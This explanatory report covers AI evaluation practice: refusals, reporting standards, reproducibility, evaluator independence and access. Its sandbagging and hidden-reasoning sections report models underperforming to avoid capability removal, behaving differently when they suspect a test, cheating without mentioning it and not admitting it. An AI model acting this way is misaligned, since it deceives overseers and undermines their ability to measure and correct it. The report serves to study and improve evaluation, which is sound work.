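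Neither score shows what the model could have done on the questions it refused. As with the tasks missing from some SWE-bench Verified runs, the tester can only give a range, with the low end assuming it would have got them all wrong and the high end all right. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's test on human pathogens, although it did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. If a model refuses 90% of the questions and gets 70% of the rest right, its true score could be from 7% to 97%. The tester also can't assume that the answered questions are typical, because models tend to refuse the most dangerous ones.

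Reviewers also have to read what follows a refusal. In one of SecureBio's protein design tasks, GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run but still earned points because it then described an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. SecureBio removed all such runs from its refusal-corrected scores. This treats stated refusals consistently, but leaves out help that a user would have received.

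To measure the most a model can do, testing a version with fewer refusals is better than any correction for refusals. OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI such a version of GPT-5.5 alongside the one it planned to release. CAISI's experts used both, switching to the version with fewer refusals when the other would not answer. A release version is still the right one for finding out what ordinary users can get, but its refusals don't guarantee safety. In SecureBio's tests, the released GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of high-risk requests with its safeguards on, while the best models refuse over 90%.

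### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

Evaluators test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving a model a reason to do badly and comparing its results with those from a test that gives no such reason. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid having its capabilities removed. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a similar finding for a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

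GPT-5.5 behaved differently when Apollo put it in a situation where high scores might lead to the removal of some of its knowledge or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model answered every question correctly on one test, both with and without the incentive to do badly. On another test, which gave it a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 52% of the samples with that incentive, compared with 0% without it. In some samples, the model named sandbagging as the subject of the test.

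The scores show that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions and did so despite this incentive. The difference between 52% and 0% suggests that the incentive, rather than the questions, led the model to recognise the test. A model that recognises a test of honesty may answer honestly for that reason, so Apollo's result can't show what GPT-5.5 would do if it believed the threat was real.

Stated suspicion alone can't explain the high score, though. Only 0.4% of the answers were wrong. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of suspicion, the model got 99.2% of those samples right. This is only partly reassuring, because a model doesn't always write down its suspicions.

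There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which researchers edited models' reasoning in tests for covert behaviour. Covert behaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they inserted such passages. The experiment did not measure sandbagging directly, but it shows why good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence.

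A test can be not worth finishing if the model is aware that it is being tested. Apollo had access to two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 but declined to give a formal assessment. According to Anthropic's system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but the model stated so much awareness of being tested that Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments.

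### Hidden reasoning and missing transcripts

A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is also hard to interpret. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.5. Apollo, quoted by Forkast, warned that Sol might be less aware of tests or that its awareness might be less visible. Forkast favours the second explanation because Sol reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor at the same reasoning effort. But a model can think about how someone will grade its work without suspecting a test.

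Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Transluce found models' answers changed slightly depending on who they believed was asking, and became more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

Models can also cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, as they often did in AISI's tests. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write at each step, rarely wrote any for the step in which it cheated. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. When asked afterwards, models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to the commands a model ran than to its explanations.

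Sometimes reviewers can't see a model's reasoning. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part of its analysis because it lacked full access to those models' reasoning. Outsiders often have no transcripts either, so they can't check a score for cheating even after someone discovers a new loophole. According to CAISI, when users found that agents on SWE-bench could see later fixes in a project's stored history, the transcripts in the benchmark's public repository allowed them to work out how much this had affected the leaderboard.

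## Reporting a result so that others can check it

Published transcripts let outsiders check a score long after the test, but many companies publish only a percentage and the name of a benchmark. Readers then can't tell what the score means, and a second evaluator can't repeat the test.

### A bare claim and a full entry

Suppose a company announces "80% on benchmark X", where X is a set of software repairs like the calendar task. This is what a full entry for the same invented result might contain:

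| Item | Full entry | If the company leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | How well the model repairs reported faults under one fixed set-up | Re-run possible, but readers may mistake 80% for the most the model can do |
| Task set | X version 2.1.0, 504 tasks, with a published hash | Prevents a re-run |
| Exclusions | Four tasks, listed by number, whose known solutions failed on the test machines before the run | Prevents an exact re-run |
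| Checkpoint | The exact saved version, which is also the one on sale | Prevents a re-run |
| Settings | High reasoning effort, temperature 1, safeguards on | Prevents an exact re-run |
| Harness | Version 3.2, with its code; command line and file editor; no internet | Prevents an exact re-run |
| Budget | 2 million tokens, one hour and 8 GB of memory per trial | Prevents an exact re-run |
| Grader | The test scripts in version 2.1.0 | Prevents an exact re-run |
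| Trials | Five per task, 2,500 in total | Re-run possible, but readers can't tell how steady the score is |
| Results by task | All 2,500 passes and failures, with transcripts | Re-run possible, but nobody can find where two runs disagree |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of 0.4 points for these tasks and 1.6 for others like them | Re-run possible, but readers may take a small lead seriously |
| Validity checks | The grader passed 2,020 trials; reviewers failed 20 of them for cheating, under written rules | Re-run possible, but a second tester who skips the review might report 80.8% |
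| Funding and conflicts | The company ran and paid for the test | Re-run possible, but readers can't take the tester's interests into account |

A second evaluator needs seven of these thirteen items to set up the same test. The other six help people judge the result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting results, therefore measures completeness separately from reproducibility. It has 28 fields, and a benchmark's completeness score is

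$$C = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{f=1}^{28}s_f$$

where $s_f$ is 1 for a field that somebody has filled in, 0 for an empty one and a fraction for one that is partly filled in. The same calculation on the thirteen items above shows why the distinction matters. An entry that lacked only the checkpoint would be 92% complete, but nobody could repeat the test. An entry with just the seven technical items would be 54% complete and repeatable.

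### Three lists of what to report

The US government's list is in NIST AI 800-2, which sets out voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as an initial public draft, released in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March. July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science still linked to that draft.

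According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the NIST draft advises testers to quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and consider publishing the result for each task as well as the total. The draft calls releasing transcripts an "emerging" practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat transcripts as a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe. When they examined transcripts from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which a pass rate can't show.

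*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how developers report tests of chemical and biological knowledge in system cards, or model reports. It has 28 criteria, each worth half a point for the minimum information and a full point for everything required. Many concern what a score means. The developer should describe the threat, give a sample question, compare the model with human experts and say how long its staff had to interpret the results before release. It should also state in advance which scores would change its conclusions. In an invented example, a developer decides before the test that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills, and that a higher score would lead to more testing.

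OpenAI's May 2026 list for outside evaluators is the most detailed about agents. It covers the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the elicitation methods, the checks for problems such as cheating and refusals, and the budget, including turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost. It doesn't mention confidence intervals. STREAM requires a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, but neither its checklist nor OpenAI's list includes results for each task.

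Neither OpenAI's list nor the STREAM checklist requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), does include the evaluator's relationship with the developer. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation.

The International Network also recommends that testers who refine their prompts record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers can then see how many times the testers revised the prompt before getting the 80% result.

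An evaluator testing an agent could reasonably use OpenAI's list for the set-up, the NIST draft for the data and STREAM for the meaning of the score. But no checklist can make the test itself good. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a badly flawed evaluation can meet their standard, STREAM, if the report gives readers enough information to see the flaws. Even with a very detailed report, readers may be unable to re-run the test, because the tasks, the harness or the model version may be private.

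### How three system cards scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM standard to assess three system cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their report, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, covers cards that were published before the standard existed. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. For most of the tests, two of them scored each criterion separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

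The number of applicable criteria varies by test, because some concern human graders and others automatic ones. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on a test about laboratory procedures and 8 of 22 on a set of long questions about biological risks. Anthropic's card met at most 11 of 23 on any test, and Google's met at most 5 of 19.

The developers could have improved their cards by copying one another. For 16 of 23 criteria, at least one card gave some of the required information, and for eight of those, at least one gave all of it. No card met the other seven criteria. For instance, none included a sample question, gave a full account of the elicitation, or specified what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

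Some omissions hid important results. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, the Virology Capabilities Test, than the model had, so that comparison is biased in Gemini's favor.

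OpenAI's card reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. The card stated that each question had a single correct option. SecureBio, which makes the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Even without that advice, OpenAI could have warned readers that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

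The study covers only three cards, all more than a year old, so it can't show what developers report today. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. They also chose companies that were already among the most open, and some other companies had published no card for their leading models.

### Three ways to check the same score

A second evaluator can repeat the run, reproduce the result with new code, or test the finding on new tasks.

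To repeat the run, the evaluator uses the same tasks, checkpoint, harness, settings and grader. This can expose a counting mistake or a lucky score that the company picked from several, but not a faulty grader, because both runs use it.

To reproduce the result with new code, the evaluator writes a harness and grader from the published description and runs them on the same tasks and model. If the scores agree, a bug in the original software probably didn't produce the 80%. If they differ, either program could be wrong, or the description may be incomplete. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) spent eight months maintaining a public collection of more than 70 evaluations contributed by volunteers. Shared code makes repeat runs much easier, but everyone who uses it also shares its bugs, so some evaluations are still worth rewriting from scratch.

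Testing on new tasks can show whether a finding holds outside the original set, but a lower score on them doesn't prove that the company reported its first score incorrectly.

These checks also differ in how closely the scores should agree. Suppose benchmark X has the same variances as the 500 coding tasks in the earlier standard-error example, and both evaluators run five trials per task. If they use the same tasks, their scores would differ by more than 1.1 points by chance only about one time in twenty. If the second evaluator uses 500 new tasks of the same kind, that threshold rises to 4.4 points. A score of 77% against the company's 80% would therefore need investigating if it came from the original tasks, but could be due to chance if it came from new ones.

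### Why exact repetition often fails

Even with a full report, a second run will rarely reproduce every pass and failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, and researchers at Princeton University found that agents frequently got different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. Reducing the randomness doesn't always solve this, because small rounding differences between computers can change which word the model chooses when two are almost equally likely.

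In a long task, one changed word can lead to a different command and then a different solution. If each of 500 steps had a 0.1% chance of causing a trial to diverge, about 39% of trials would do so. Evaluators should therefore compare success rates, overall and for each task, instead of expecting individual trials to match.

Results also become harder to check over time. A company can change a model's safety filters or default settings without changing its name, so a report should give the dates of the run as well as the exact version. Developers also retire old models, which is one reason METR could not re-estimate every model when it revised its time-horizon tasks. The test environment can disappear too, since a live website can't be preserved in a container the way the calendar program and its libraries can.

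Saved outputs make some checks possible even when the model is no longer available. If the tester keeps the finished code from all 2,500 trials, someone can rerun the grader on it years later. That would check the grading and the arithmetic, but not whether the model could produce the same work again.

### What to withhold and how to mark it

Some details should stay private. A biology question could help someone make a weapon, a description of how testers got past a safeguard could help criminals do the same, and a published task may end up in training data. ISED suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, which may need a full account of any weakness to fix it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for audits, with a redacted report for the public and the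 full one for the company's board, executives and, in some cases, regulators.

A redacted test question can still give readers useful information. STREAM blacks out the pathogen and the method in its sample biology question but keeps the question's structure. It also notes roughly how many words were removed from the answer, and that the question was slightly harder than average for the test. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one such example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole benchmark.

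A tester can describe a secret task set without releasing it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports on DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with CAISI (now called CAISSI). Scale withheld the data but disclosed the number of questions (600), the subjects they cover and the fact that reviewers with doctorates checked them. A tester can also publish each model's results by task number, so that readers can compare two models task by task without seeing the questions.

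The report should mark every omission, because readers can't otherwise tell whether details were withheld or the step was never carried out. A good note would state what is missing, why, and who has seen it: "We have withheld the prompts because they contain a way around the safeguards. An independent institute has read them and confirms that we tried six methods of elicitation." STREAM similarly gives credit for withheld information if the developer says it shared the details with an independent party and that party makes its own statement about them. How far readers can trust that statement depends on the party that makes it.

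These reasons for withholding details rarely apply to the number of tasks and trials, the confidence interval or the evaluator's funding. Publishing those details would not help an attacker or reveal an answer, so a developer that leaves them out should have to explain why.

### Correcting a published result

In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the statistical analysis behind its time horizons. The correction lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%, although the models' passes and failures had not changed. Rerunning the same analysis code would have repeated the error, but someone who wrote new code from a description of the method might have found it.

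A 20% reduction is small compared with the uncertainty in a single time horizon, which is usually about a factor of two in either direction. But random errors tend to average out over many models, and this one pushed the recent estimates the same way. If horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January for models since 2023, a 20% reduction is equivalent to

$$131 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 42 \text{ days}$$

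of progress.

Readers can make another mistake by comparing figures from before and after the correction. METR's January estimate of a 320-minute horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction. If the full 20% reduction applied to that model, its corrected horizon would be 256 minutes. A newer model with a corrected horizon of 320 minutes would then look no better than Opus 4.5, although its horizon would be 25% longer.

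A reader who finds two figures for one model can check METR's list of changes to learn why they differ, but people who copied the January table into an article or spreadsheet might not hear about the correction. A correction should therefore give the old and new values for every affected result, the cause, and any conclusion that no longer holds.

A correct result can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The same rule would suit test scores. If the company in the example lowered the model's default reasoning effort in June, the 80% would still be a correct record of the March test, but the company should stop using it to describe what customers get.

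## Making an evaluator independent

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence. That influence could come from the developer or from whoever supplies the computing, money and model access. Naming the funder in a report doesn't show whether the evaluator was free to reach a different conclusion. The evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests over time, so a group that may publish anything but has money for only one more month doesn't qualify.

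### Terms that a contract can settle

Much of this depends on clauses that anyone with a copy of the contract could check. These examples are invented:

| Question | Clause that favours the developer | Clause that protects the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | The evaluator tests the topics on the developer's list | The evaluator chooses the tests and may report what it could not examine |
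| Who pays? | The fee is due once the developer accepts the report | The fee is fixed and due before testing starts |
| What access and time? | "Reasonable access" before release | A named checkpoint, with and without safeguards, for 20 business days |
| Who may speak to staff? | The developer supplies a list of names | The evaluator may contact any employee in confidence |
| Who controls publication? | The developer approves the text | The developer may remove trade secrets, and the evaluator may say that it did |
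| Can the developer drop the evaluator? | Either side may leave at any time | The contract covers the next three models, and the developer must publish its reasons for ending it early |

OpenAI says it asks outside laboratories to do open-ended testing with their own methods. OpenAI set narrower terms when it asked METR to review how its staff had retrained the gpt-oss models for misuse. According to METR (2025), a recommendation was in scope only if it improved elicitation or added tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be implemented within 14 business days with obtainable data. METR examined the work on two of the three risk categories in OpenAI's safety policy and did not consider whether publishing the weights was wise. The time limit was reasonable for a review just before a launch, but it excluded any improvement that would take a month, however important. METR published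 these limits, so a careful reader won't mistake its review for an endorsement of the release.

The risk of being dropped is the hardest to remove by contract, because a developer can choose not to invite the evaluator to test its next model. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on how people who depend on a company's infrastructure may avoid findings that could cost them access, even if nobody censors them. METR's recent history is somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with it in November, five months after METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating. But outsiders can't tell whether METR or any other evaluator has softened a report to protect its access.

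### The AEF-1 standard

In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing groups, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the forum's eight founding members: Transluce, METR, RAND, SecureBio, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute and Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It also reports that the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, has endorsed the standard's key provisions. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, describes under five headings how it applies the standard.

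**Access and resources.** AEF-1 requires evaluators to have enough technical access to assess what they are testing. Adan and colleagues summarise this as being able to make open-ended queries at a minimum and ideally to inspect the model's internals, with enough time and computing power for exploratory tests. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will get and another without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio considers its access inadequate, it says so in its public report.

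**Conflicts of interest.** SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, and it discloses which arrangement applies. It never accepts payment that depends on the results, and it gives developers no financial or organisational control over its work.

An evaluator has analytic autonomy when it decides on the methods, the interpretation and the wording of its report. SecureBio, for example, shows developers its report before publication, but only so that they can identify confidential business information.

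SecureBio's reports state which tests it ran, with what software and settings, on which versions of the model and for how long. They also explain how any limits on its access probably affected its judgement of the risk.

SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and anything that could help someone cause biological harm from its reports. Developers may not remove a result for being unfavourable. SecureBio states in the report whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

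SecureBio also goes beyond the standard. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote SecureBio's findings out of context, and it issues corrections. It gives developers only summary scores, because results for each task would show them what to train for. As a result, developers can't check on which tasks their own results differ from SecureBio's.

AEF-1 gives an evaluator a written list of conditions to show a developer during negotiations, which is useful for a small group facing a large company. But an evaluator that adopts the standard can't force the developer to meet it. SecureBio got four days with Astra instead of the five OpenAI had agreed to, and its own practices allow it to publish anyway if it discloses the shortage. Journalists and customers may then repeat the result without mentioning the shortage. A stricter rule would require evaluators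 whose access fell below a stated minimum to publish their scores without an overall judgement.

### Access levels for the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term precisely. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels. Each level covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how much time they get.

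| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries to several checkpoints and to versions without safety training; raw chain of thought; filters on or off | Also extra training on the evaluator's data, control of how the model chooses words, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also a full view of the model's internal activity, the power to change it, and custom training objectives |
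| Information | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Also the methods of internal tests and the settings of tools | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
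| Matching term in the code | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |
| Suggested use | A minor update or low-risk model | A large jump in capability | A release that depends on the result |

Token probabilities are the figures from which a model picks its next word. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of choosing the right option on a multiple-choice question. An evaluator who sees only its answers would need about 100 trials to estimate that chance to within 9 points. One who sees the probabilities can read the 70% directly, as long as the model answers without reasoning first. An evaluator who can also read the model's internal activity may find signs of sandbagging that never appear in its answers. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have shown the value of such methods mainly on open models, and that no outside evaluator had tried them on a closed one by January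 2026.

Giving more access on one part rarely makes up for giving too little on another. An evaluator with four days can't read thousands of pages of internal reports, and even complete information about the training data won't reveal some hidden behaviours that are easy to find by examining the model's internals. Developers should therefore state how much access they gave on each of the three parts. Otherwise, a developer that gives AL2 model access for only four days could claim to have met AL2.

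Some developers have not met even AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and less than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under the code 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues still think leading developers could provide AL2, most parts of which they have already granted to someone at some time. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on public information about access and that others may read the code differently.

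The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The AI Act mentions access through an API and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would specify that this includes the model's weights, the systems that host it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, welcomed the draft partly because clear wording would reduce the risk of long court battles over access. A legal right to access would also prevent a developer from dropping an evaluator by refusing it the next model.

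### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) attribute the pledges to mounting public and political pressure in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

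OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms at length. The table compares them with those of the summer pilot, Transluce's agreement and METR's agreement with Anthropic:

| | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer pilot | Two researchers for three weeks, under escort and on OpenAI's devices; internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
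| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |

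Apollo's terms are clearly better than the summer pilot's. If everyone works full time, its team will spend about 17 times as many hours at OpenAI as the two pilot researchers did. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, so readers will know when something important is missing.

The terms for the other two assessors are less clear. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI promised METR only "agreed access" without defining it, and that a footnote described the work as less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the wording of the announcement is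 easy to check.

Goodfire's researchers will study the model's internal activity. Apparently, no outside evaluator had this kind of access to a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its reports are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That makes it partly a supplier of debugging services, which readers should consider when judging its public reports.

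Anthropic's other assessor, Accenture, raises a different problem. Kalkar and colleagues report that the two companies set up a full evaluation practice together. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one testing contract, but a damaging evaluation could hurt its business promoting Anthropic's products. A contract that protects only the testing fee would leave that larger conflict in place. The evaluation team could at least report to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales of those products.

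### What assessors may learn from employees

OpenAI's rules on conversations with staff have drawn some of the sharpest criticism. Apollo may talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

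Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo assessor that a monitoring system was off for ten days in August. If the assessor finds the gap in the system's logs, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't report the gap, but it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits the conclusions.

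It makes sense to check what employees say, because an engineer may misremember or know only part of the facts, and the confirmation rule does this fairly well. The rule about unapproved employees is harder to defend, because a worried engineer would have to let the company know before saying anything important. That could discourage the people assessors most need to hear from.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Those messages could show that staff had discussed a fault that was left out of formal documents. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

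Short visits also limit what assessors can learn. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated the incident. They had two days on site at first and six in total. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

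### Why the companies set limits

Developers worry most that evaluators will leak their secrets. CNA reports that AI companies fear embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues explain that this might happen even if the evaluators are honest, because someone who tests models for three companies is unlikely to forget at the third what worked at the first two. An evaluator with access to a model's token probabilities could also work out details of its size and structure, and a leaked list of weaknesses in a safety filter would help criminals.

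Other industries already let inspectors handle secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts, access limited to what each person needs, records of every file opened and reading rooms on the company's premises. The summer pilot used devices that never left the building. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has drawn up a list of controls and a matrix of the risks of different kinds of access. Google supported its project, so developers also help to fund research on how outsiders should inspect them.

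Developers also have to spend staff time supervising visiting evaluators and answering their questions, and their own employees know the models best. NTIA, a US telecommunications agency, concluded in an earlier report that internal evaluations were more mature than independent ones, and that outside scrutiny might make companies less willing to examine themselves rigorously. It still judged self-assessment unlikely to be enough, because people may be more forgiving when they evaluate their own work.

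These concerns can justify redacting technical details, vetting visitors and keeping the weights on the company's servers. They are a much weaker reason to let the developer choose the questions or the interviewees. Anthropic faces the same rivals as OpenAI yet has given METR broad access, which suggests OpenAI could safely offer more. It would be better still if a body outside both companies vetted the assessors, so that a developer could not use security as a pretext to reject a critic.

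Kalkar and colleagues object more broadly that evaluations on the developers' terms will come to seem normal and will answer only the questions that matter to developers. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients needs to know how well the model works there, and no embedded assessor is studying that. Most of these researchers work for organisations concerned with evaluation in everyday settings, so they have a stake in the argument, but embedded assessors do leave this gap.

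### What OpenAI got for funding FrontierMath

The FrontierMath benchmark shows how a funder can gain privileges that other developers lack. Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support that December, at about the time OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored roughly 25%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

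Epoch AI later explained that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 announcement. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally promised not to train its models on them. Epoch AI said it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open, and promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access in future projects. It also set aside about 50 problems to check OpenAI's scores, and would not give OpenAI the solutions.

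Nobody outside OpenAI could verify the verbal promise. Even if OpenAI kept it, the company could still have used the problems to compare checkpoints or adjust prompts, while its competitors had no such opportunity. The held-out set is a real protection but a small one. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, with one trial each, the gap between its scores on 50 held-out problems and the other 250 has a standard error of

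$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{50}+\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{250}} \approx 6.7 \text{ points}$$

The model would have to score about 13 points lower on the held-out problems before chance became an unlikely explanation. An advantage of 5 points would probably go undetected.

A better contract would have given Epoch AI ownership of the problems, put in writing OpenAI's promise not to train on them, and allowed Epoch AI to name its funder from the first day. OpenAI could still have paid for a harder benchmark without getting an early advantage on it.

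### Ways to pay

Tech Policy Press describes the funding of independent assessors as brittle, because many are small and may come to depend on the companies they assess. Each alternative removes some of that pressure and adds some of its own:

| Source of money | Pressure it removes | Pressure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | The evaluator need not search for donors | It may lose a client after a harsh report |
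| Free access and tokens, without a fee | The evaluator's salaries don't depend on the developer | The developer can still withdraw the tools |
| Pooled industry fund | No single company can cut off all the money | Companies may together favour lenient evaluators |
| Levy required by law | Companies can't stop paying | They may lobby over the rate and over who distributes the money |
| Philanthropy | The evaluator needs no money from the industry | Donors' priorities shape the questions, and grants end |
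| Government budget | The evaluator needs neither clients nor donors | Ministers can cut the budget or prefer good news about national companies |

A pooled fund protects evaluators best if no contributor dominates it. If ten companies each pay $2 million into a $20 million fund, one that leaves in anger removes 10% of the money. If the largest company pays $12 million of the $20 million, its departure would remove 60%, and the fund's managers would know that when they chose an evaluator.

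An evaluator's independence also depends on who distributes its funding. Kalkar and colleagues treat collecting funds and distributing them as separate problems. A levy on developers would change little if each developer could still choose its own evaluator. The Transaction Processing Performance Council partly separates payment from choice in its database benchmarks, since the vendor pays the auditor but must choose one from the council's list. For AI tests, an independent body could go further and assign the evaluator.

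Philanthropy has helped evaluators avoid depending on developers' fees. Adan and colleagues count a grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because nobody can withdraw it at will, but count a company's free credits only in part. METR takes no fee but relies on developers for access and tokens, so it has more secure control over its salaries than over its tools. Philanthropic money can also raise doubts, as the criticism of evaluators' ties to effective altruism shows.

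Governments can run the tests as well as pay for them. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) describes a scheme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. The scheme's first three tasks cover image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. This setup keeps developers away from the questions and the grading, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

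None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access to an unreleased model. Even an institute with a budget guaranteed for ten years can't test a model before launch if the developer refuses. Of these options, a levy with an outside body to assign evaluators would remove the most commercial pressure, but only if evaluators also had a legal right of access. Some American states have begun to recognise or license evaluators, though a licence alone doesn't oblige a developer to give them access.

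### Who can evaluate at all

Few organisations can afford to test the leading models thoroughly. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $359,000, excluding salaries. That covers one model on one benchmark, with a single run of each set-up. A university group with a $50,000 grant could have paid for one or two of the runs.

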